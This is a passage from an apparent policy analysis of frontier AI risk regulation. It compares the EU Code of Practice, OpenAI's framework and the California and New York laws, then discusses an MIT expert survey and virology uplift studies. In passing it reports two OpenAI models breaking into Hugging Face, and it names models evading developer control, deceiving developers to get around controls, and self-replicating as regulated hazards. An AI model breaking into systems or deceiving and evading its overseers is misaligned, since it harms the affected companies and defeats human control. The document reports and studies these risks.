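For the four named risks and every other risk that remains, the company writes scenarios for how the harm might happen. It then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. The estimate can be as rough as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". The company has to reduce any unacceptable risk before going ahead.

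Two of the drafters' own examples suggest how much the second step matters. Sexual images of people who did not consent are plainly harmful, but weaker models can make them too, so a company could conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and drop it. Concentration of power is a stronger candidate because it may well depend on having the best model, may be hard to reverse, and needs only a few people. But the company would then have to assess a risk that it might itself cause.

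The procedure classifies risks as systemic or not systemic but does not rank them by severity. A company estimates expected harm in detail only after a risk is on the list. This partly avoids the circular dependence between severity estimates and tests, because the company can list a hazard on rough grounds and test for it afterwards. The drawback is that it must test for every hazard it lists.

Signatories also accept that they should extrapolate from trends in research and adoption to identify risks when the scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. For each risk with tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies.

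### Enforcement since August 2026, and OpenAI's response

Companies' duties under this part of the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

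The Office has few staff to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 staff in the evaluation unit, whereas the Code's drafters had called for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, then complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. 高 reports that he urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

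OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework publicly summarizes the framework the company adopted under the Code. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, so the EU's list supplements the company's own ranking.

The document covers the EU's four risks and no others. OpenAI adopted the EU's definitions of cyber offence and weapons risk almost word for word. For loss of control, it combined the EU's definition with California's, which adds autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. For cyber offence, it set three tiers that it calls measurable. A model reaches the highest tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

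The Code requires a signatory to estimate the probability and severity of each identified risk and to set measurable tiers for each of the four. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for three of them but not yet for manipulation, and it has no tiers for manipulation either. On its face, this falls short of the Code. OpenAI prefers to monitor manipulation after release, which amounts to objecting that manipulation, though it may be a real risk, does not belong on a list of risks a company must measure in advance.

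The public summary may leave things out, since the AI Office is entitled to the full version. The summary also contains no forecast of when OpenAI's models will reach higher tiers, although the Code requires one in the full framework.

OpenAI reports no fifth risk. It describes a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments, but names no candidate that it considered and rejected. Perhaps nothing else met the three essential characteristics, but an outsider cannot tell whether that is the reason or whether OpenAI never searched seriously.

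### California and New York

California's legislators wrote a shorter list with numerical criteria. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) calls SB 53 the first U.S. law of its kind. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those developers must publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*, with thresholds they define themselves.

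The definition in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) has two parts, and a risk must satisfy both. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also contribute by doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
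- carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's condition about human oversight excludes a lot. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid and did $2 billion of damage, the attack would be cyber offence under the EU's Code. It probably would not count as a cyberattack by the model under SB 53, because people supervised the model throughout, though the law would cover the same attack if the model had carried it out on its own.

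Legislators also excluded information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form. This resembles OpenAI's requirement that a risk be net new, except that the public source must be something other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer therefore cannot excuse dangerous advice by showing that a rival's chatbot already gives it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators added this exemption while amending the bill. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

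That last change means an incident like the Hugging Face break-in can be a clear warning about a hazard on California's list without the law requiring anyone to report it. A company must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, the remaining ground for a report is that the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

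New York's RAISE Act originally had a different threshold, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarised as "critical harm" of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the definition with California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

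From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but its mandate does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new oversight office will report yearly from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the state's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk. Either state would need new legislation to change that definition.

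### The American focus on "demonstrable" risks

Government testing bodies also set priorities by deciding what to test. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave CAISI a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control and nuclear weapons are not among the examples. Influence on the public appears only in a separate task, on malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

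The Commerce Department did not define "demonstrable", which can mean that someone could show the risk in a test or that someone already has. On the looser reading, parts of loss of control qualify, since researchers had published tests of self-replication by April 2025. On the stricter reading, the center would have to wait for a demonstration before it gave a hazard priority, and the lack of a test would become a reason not to build one. The phrase "such as" also leaves the list open to other risks.

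The center tests models under voluntary agreements, often with safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Federal priorities narrowed further in June 2026, when an executive order set up a classified assessment that covers only the cyber capabilities of models. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch errors. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), but it had still not published the framework by 10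 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

The framework came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Testing for hacking skill is a reasonable response, but it does not show whether a model will break into systems unasked, which is part of the loss-of-control risk on the EU's list.

By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The British institute has no regulation to enforce either, but its published work extends beyond weapons and hacking. Its RepliBench tests, for example,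 examine self-replication, a hazard that OpenAI had just moved off its main list.

### The thresholds side by side

| Document | Deaths or injuries | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | No number | No number |
| SB 53, and RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| RAISE Act as first signed | At least 100 deaths | $1 billion |
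| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| CAISI's 2025 priorities | No number | No number |

OpenAI counts only deaths in the figure it gives regulators, while California also counts serious injuries. A chemical release that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference may have little practical effect, because OpenAI gives its figure as one example of severe harm and elsewhere commits to managing catastrophic risks as California defines them.

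The lists of conduct affect which risks are covered more than the numerical thresholds do. If someone used a model to hold personal conversations with millions of voters, deceived them and tipped a close election, that would be harmful manipulation under the EU's Code, which requires no minimum number of deaths. It would not be a catastrophic risk in California or New York, even if riots followed and killed 60 people. Persuading voters is not on either state's list of conduct, so lowering the death threshold would not make the case qualify.

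### Fixed lists and open procedures

With a fixed list, a company knows in advance which tests it will need and cannot argue its way out of an awkward hazard. After OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, the EU's list obliged it to address manipulation again. Listing the hazard did not produce a usable test, yet the Code requires measurable tiers for all four named risks and allows no alternative. This rule keeps companies from avoiding tiers simply by declaring them unsuitable.

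A fixed list is slow to correct. The Code's drafters recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates only in exceptional cases. In July 2025 they gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models, and within a year OpenAI was testing models that could break into another company's systems. The drafters also did not explain each choice separately, so reviewers will lack stated reasons that they can check against new evidence.

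An open procedure can respond faster. Signatories must consider incidents involving similar models, so every signatory's next assessment should consider the Hugging Face break-in, whatever the list contains. But each company decides for itself whether an extra risk qualifies, and each one it identifies commits it to more scenarios, more tests and usually outside evaluators. A weak search therefore creates less work than a good one, and the two may look much the same in a report. OpenAI identified four risks and no others, as one would expect from a weak search, although a careful search could have produced the same result.

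The AI Office could find out which it was, because the European Commission's text requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the Office on request. The Office can also tell companies about a new hazard, which they must then consider when they compile their candidates. It could therefore widen the search without an amendment to the Code. To do so, it would need staff who follow the technology closely. The drafters warned in 2025 that nobody at the Office had that job, and they asked for a foresight unit to do it.

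## A survey in which 272 experts ranked 24 risks

Alexander Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists to rate 24 kinds of AI risk on a common scale, and published the results in June 2026 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey was an attempt to weigh risks against one another openly, whereas the drafters of the EU's Code did not show how they had done so. The 24 risks come from the same MIT list that Coggins and colleagues compared with OpenAI's framework, and range from toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

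### How the survey worked

The researchers used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds and read a summary of the panel's answers and reasons between rounds. When experts meet in person, they tend to go along with the majority or the most senior person, and anonymity weakens that pressure. Experts may also seem to disagree when they have only understood a term differently. Reading each other's reasons gives them a chance to notice this, so any disagreement that remains is more likely to be real. But the method cannot correct a mistake that most of the panel shares, and experts who see the group's average may move towards it without having learned anything.

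Experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions to qualify. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or put themselves forward, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of its members came from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

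The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw the panel's ratings and comments and could revise their own answers. In total, 214 experts finished all three rounds. Each expert rated severity only for risks in which they had claimed expertise, so every risk had a different set of judges. Environmental harm had 34 judges, and lack of transparency had 163.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The scale describes ten areas of harm, including these three:

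| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
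| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

A loss of $50 billion doesn't fall into any of the survey's severity levels. The researchers first set the minimum loss for a financial catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot with six experts because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

Experts answered for two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, organisations and governments continue their present practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The researchers deliberately kept this description short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

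### How the answers became a ranking

The researchers ranked the risks by mean severity, which is the average of the levels from 1 to 5, weighted by the points each level received. If expert A gives the five levels 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20%, the mean is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.45. If expert B gives them 0%, 5%, 50%, 40% and 5%, the mean is also 3.45.

But the two experts disagree a great deal. If we value each severity level at the lowest financial loss in its range, A's expected loss is about $20 billion and B's is about $5 billion. Mean severity doesn't show this difference because it treats every step on the scale as the same size, when the top step is far larger than the others. The probability of catastrophe is therefore a better guide to expected harm.

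These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
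| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

The five risks are practically tied on mean severity. The gap between the highest and lowest is 0.05, which would disappear if every expert on false information moved five of their 100 points up one level.

The probabilities of catastrophe differ more, but their intervals overlap. Each interval shows how much the average might change with a different panel of similar experts. It does not cover the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group. Two risks can still differ when their intervals overlap. For example, the estimate for dangerous capabilities is 8.7 points above the one for false information. A rough calculation that treats the two panels as separate samples gives an interval of about 2 to 15 points for that difference, so the order of those two is probably real. The same calculation cannot separate dangerous capabilities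 from competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, or power centralization.

Which risks make the list also depends on the measure. The experts put the probability of catastrophe from misalignment at about 17%, and the trade news site PPC Land reports 17% for environmental harm too. Both rank above false information by that measure, but neither is in the top five by mean severity. Visitors to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, a page of interactive charts, can sort the risks by either measure.

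In a separate question, all 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, whatever their specialism. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, came eighth on this question but only twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have weighed concerns that the severity scale does not fully capture.

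### How far the experts disagreed

Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the severity ratings moved between rounds, but others could work this out from the published data. Written comments show that some experts changed their minds. One revised their scores for competitive dynamics after reading the panel's comments and concluding that companies' haste could be a cause of many severe harms. Others explained why they kept their ratings. Without a figure for the whole panel, it is hard to tell what the second and third rounds achieved.

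The researchers also set no standard for agreement on severity, because they considered the usual cut-offs unsuitable for answers spread over five levels. But they report that the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was. The experts disagreed more about dangerous capabilities, misalignment and power centralization, which have no historical record, than about risks such as cybercrime. Disagreement about the top-ranked risk was therefore among the widest in the survey, which its average does not show.

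The comments on misalignment illustrate the range of views. One expert extrapolated from benchmarks and studies of how long a task models can complete, and thought catastrophe quite likely under business as usual. This expert was partly restating existing test results. Another expected many smaller failures by specialised systems, and a third doubted that AI tools could yet form goals of their own.

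### Whether the ranking can order a testing programme

The top-ranked risk, "dangerous capabilities", would be little help to a company that wanted to test for the worst hazard first, because it combines most of the things the company might test for. Its definition includes deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyberattack, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and self-replication. OpenAI tracks cyberattack and AI self-improvement, moved self-replication to research, and dropped persuasion. The survey can't show whether OpenAI chose well, because the experts gave all of these capabilities a single rating.

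Weapons and cyberattacks also have their own entry, for cases where people deliberately use AI as a tool. The researchers acknowledge that a model which helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both headings. They kept the categories broad because finer ones would have made a three-round survey too long.

Two of the other top risks, competitive dynamics and power centralization, are not properties of a model. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, as calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If he is right, part of its 16.6% probably consists of catastrophes that experts also counted under other risks. Power centralization depends on who owns the models and how they use them. Its high rating is a reason to look again at the EU's Code, which mentions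 concentration of power only as an example for companies to consider. But the rating is more an argument for competition policy than for a new test.

The definition of catastrophe is also a problem. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counts, which implies a value of $100,000 per death. Governments in rich countries usually value preventing a death in the millions of dollars, so the financial threshold is much easier to reach. One expert pointed out that it would be met if a million software engineers, each earning $100,000, lost their jobs for a year. That would count as a catastrophe even in a future that was good for most people.

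The experts also seem to have interpreted the threshold differently. In several comments, experts put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over the five years, and concluded that cyberattacks and scams already exceed it. This reading counts the combined losses from ordinary crime as a catastrophe, whereas California's law counts only single incidents. One expert could therefore rate weapons with an engineered pandemic in mind, while another gave cyberattacks the same rating because of annual hacking losses. The average of 21% does not show which kind of harm they had in mind, and a company would need quite different tests for the two.

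### More than 5% for everything

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, every estimate fell but remained above 5%, and competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, and weapons and cyberattacks were each at 12%. Power centralization was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment.

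If the 24 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. Under business as usual, with 18 risks at 10% and the other six at 5%, it would be 1 − 0.90^18 × 0.95^6, or about 89%.

In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against this calculation because the categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact. An epidemic that someone caused with an AI's help could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and governance failure at once. The risks also share causes, since hasty competition would make several of them worse. Both kinds of dependence can bring the combined probability well below 71%, but not below the highest single probability, which is 12% with mitigations and 21.5% without.

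Even the lowest estimates stay above 5%, which overlap does not explain. The list includes unequal performance across social groups, which is a real harm but is unlikely to cause a million deaths. It also includes AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer. The severity scale has no column for harm to AI systems, and one expert was more than 99.999% sure that this risk was nothing.

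The format of the question probably explains part of the result. When people divide 100 points among five boxes, they are inclined to leave a few points in each, and they tend to think in fives and tens. One expert, whose estimates for the two scenarios differed by about five points, wondered how much bias lay behind such round numbers. A few high answers also raise an average considerably. If nine experts answer 0% and one answers 50%, the average is 5%. An average of 5% may therefore mean little more than that some experts would not rule the catastrophe out. The same habits may have inflated the higher figures too, so the order of the risks is more trustworthy than the percentages.

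Saeri and colleagues reply to some of this in advance. They describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated real-world frequencies. They add that the 10% line is a descriptive reference level and that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. Burnham quotes Slattery as saying the results are "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now".

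This is a good defence of the survey as a record of opinion, but the researchers also use the 10% line in a stronger sense. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's web page, states that most risk frameworks would treat such a probability as "intolerable" and require action. In MIT Sloan's press release, co-author Neil Thompson makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. Safety limits in those industries concern how often accidents are likely to happen, so comparing the survey with them requires some reason to think that the experts' beliefs match real frequencies.

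There is not much evidence yet that the panel's estimates are accurate. The researchers concede that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with proven records do. They find their averages consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that would allow a true figure of 2% where the panel gave 20%. Researchers have scored some forecasts about virology, but nobody can score these estimates yet because the five-year period runs until 2030. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 fits the panel's high rating for cyberattack, but it was far below the threshold for catastrophe.

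For now, the ranking gives a company some reason to test whether a model helps with weapons and cyberattacks before testing for toxic content, but no way to choose between weapons and cyberattacks. The survey also didn't cover how easily each risk could be reduced, which matters because the value of a test depends partly on what a company could do with the result. Saeri and colleagues suggest follow-up surveys to examine the risks within the highest-priority categories and develop a better severity scale. These surveys would be more useful for planning tests if they also covered deaths and financial losses separately and had the same experts compare the hazards directly.

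## Virology: expert forecasts checked against two results

Unlike the MIT panel's estimates, two sets of expert forecasts about AI and virology can already be checked against results. In the first, experts predicted when a model would match leading virologists on a written test, and most gave dates about five years too late. In the second, experts predicted how much models would help beginners in a real laboratory, and they expected far more help than the beginners got.

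### A risk estimate tied to a test score

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios, in each of which models had acquired a particular ability. These questions are more useful to a company than the MIT survey's because they tie the risk to something a tester can observe.

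The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters gave similar answers. At the minimum of 100,000 deaths, the increase of 1.2 percentage points adds 1,200 expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000).

The experts gave a slightly lower figure, 1.25%, for a scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. That is odd, because a high test score is worrying only as a sign that a model could help people do this kind of work. With 46 answers, the small gap could be noise, but the experts do not seem to have distinguished much between a high score and a practical ability.

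### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the test to find out whether models could help virologists work out why an experiment failed, as colleagues usually do. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The answers depend largely on *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up through practice and conversation and rarely write down.

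According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists with an average of nearly six years' research experience wrote more than 500 candidate questions. Other experts reviewed each one without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio threw out any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which included an image.

SecureBio set a human baseline by giving virologists questions on the methods they had named as their specialities. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered. The human score is low because each question's correct answer is one that a few experts agreed on, and individual experts often miss it. SecureBio thinks models do well because they have absorbed scattered advice from many specialists.

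SecureBio left general methods of molecular and cell biology out of the test, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. It also says that the test does not measure hazardousness as such, since every technique in it is part of ordinary research. A high score shows that a model can answer a well-posed question. A beginner first has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it, and then tell a good answer from a bad one.

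### A forecast that was already out of date

Most participants in the 2025 survey did not expect a model to match the top team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio to compare models with teams of virologists, and found that o3 had reached that level by April 2025. Models had probably also gained a second ability on the list, giving strong answers to long questions about making biological threats.

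The forecasters went wrong mainly by underestimating what models could already do. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, could already beat the median virologist on the test, but nobody knew this until SecureBio built and ran it. The forecasters had no long series of past scores to extrapolate from, and many of the people who knew virology best had little experience with the models. When SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether they used language models in their work, all of them said no.

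Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the yearly risk had now risen fivefold. The actual change in risk depended on what a person could do with a model that scored so well.

### The trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested this directly in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters switched off.

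The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks followed the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, so participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

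The three core tasks, out of five, were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three. Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so, as did five of the 76 without access. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

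| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but only the result for cell culture came close to statistical significance. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in the group's favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people who were doing badly may have been more likely to stop coming.

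The models also seem to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with models had a larger share of people reach each step, except the final one in assembling DNA. In cell culture, the group with models succeeded about six days sooner.

### What a trial of this size could miss

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and at those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

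Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. So if models had raised success from 7% to 12%, the trial would have missed it nearly two times in three.

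The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The results suggest that mid-2025 models probably helped a little and almost certainly did not make success on a typical task three times as likely.

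### How the forecasters did

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median forecasts with the actual results.

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
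|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The panel's clearest mistake was about the group with models. Five of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded, which by a rough calculation is compatible with a true rate of 2% to 15%, so the forecast of 12% may have been about right. Four of the 77 people in the group with models succeeded, which is compatible with about 1% to 13%, and the forecast of 27% is far outside that range. The forecasts imply that models would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, while the trial is compatible with a change between a loss of about 9 points and a gain of about 6.

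The proportional gain is harder to rule out. The forecasts imply that models would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore refuted only the number of extra successes the forecasters expected.

The virologists made the forecasts furthest from the actual rates, but they also expected the smallest proportional gain. They overrated the beginners much more than they overrated the models, perhaps because people who have done this work for years have forgotten how hard it was at first. The smaller expected gain fits the interviews in *Virologist Opinions*, in which virologists doubted that general-purpose models could help novices write detailed experimental plans.

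The superforecasters came closest, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that companies should consult them instead of virologists. There were only 17 virologists, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested between types of forecaster was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the answers, the order of the three groups stayed the same more than 75% of the time, which is suggestive at best.

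### From a test score to an epidemic

The experts underestimated how well models would do on the test and overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. The first error lowers a risk estimate and the second raises it. If the researchers had asked only for the final probability of an epidemic, the errors could have partly cancelled out and gone unnoticed.

They also show which part of the reasoning was weakest. Predicting an epidemic from a test score assumes that a high score means useful advice for the attacker, that the advice leads to success in the laboratory, and that this success leads to a weapon and a release. The trial examined the first two assumptions. Participants could use o3, the model that had outscored 94% of the virologists, so a weaker model cannot explain the poor result.

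The forecasters' estimates for other scenarios point to the same weakness. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage.

| If this happened | Yearly risk | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| A model matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% | First survey |
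| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | First survey |
| A repeat trial finds 25% success with models and 5% without | 0.7% | Second survey |
| A repeat trial finds 50% success | 1.3% | Second survey |

The two panels roughly agreed about the danger if half of all beginners could do the laboratory work, even though the tasks and definitions differed. The first panel's estimate for the test score looks wrong. The panel judged that a model matching the top team would be at least as dangerous as half of all non-experts being able to make a virus. When a model did match the top team, only about one beginner in 20 completed the core tasks with its help.

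The second panel gave a baseline risk of 0.3%, although o3 had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two panels had different members and answered slightly different questions, so the experts did not contradict themselves. But a company that had raised its risk estimate fivefold in April 2025 would have found little support for the new figure from the second panel later that year.

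When the panel learned the results of the trial, 65 of its 77 members answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a small change for such a surprising result, but it may be reasonable, since most of the baseline risk could come from trained people or from accidents, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about either.

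The middle half of the first-round answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If no outbreak occurs in 2028, that will not show who was right, because nearly all of these forecasters expected no outbreak, whether they said 0.005% or 1%.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This suggests that they lacked tacit knowledge, which is easier to convey in a video than in text. But models also gave a lot of wrong advice, which is easier to fix than a lack of tacit knowledge.

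Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before starting the lab work, and a good enough model should be able to make these choices alone. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 participants who had models and requested materials had requested the right ones. But the notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

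The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41% (12 out of 29) instead of 21% (12 out of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and respond better to badly written questions. The researchers expect a new trial could find more uplift.

The 41% figure probably overstates how well the average beginner would do, because people who worked out the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. The internet group also did slightly better on this task without any advice from models. Still, the reanalysis weakens the idea that beginners will always fail for lack of practice. It also helps explain how a model could do so well on the virology test and so badly here, because assembling DNA is general molecular biology, which SecureBio deliberately left out of that test.

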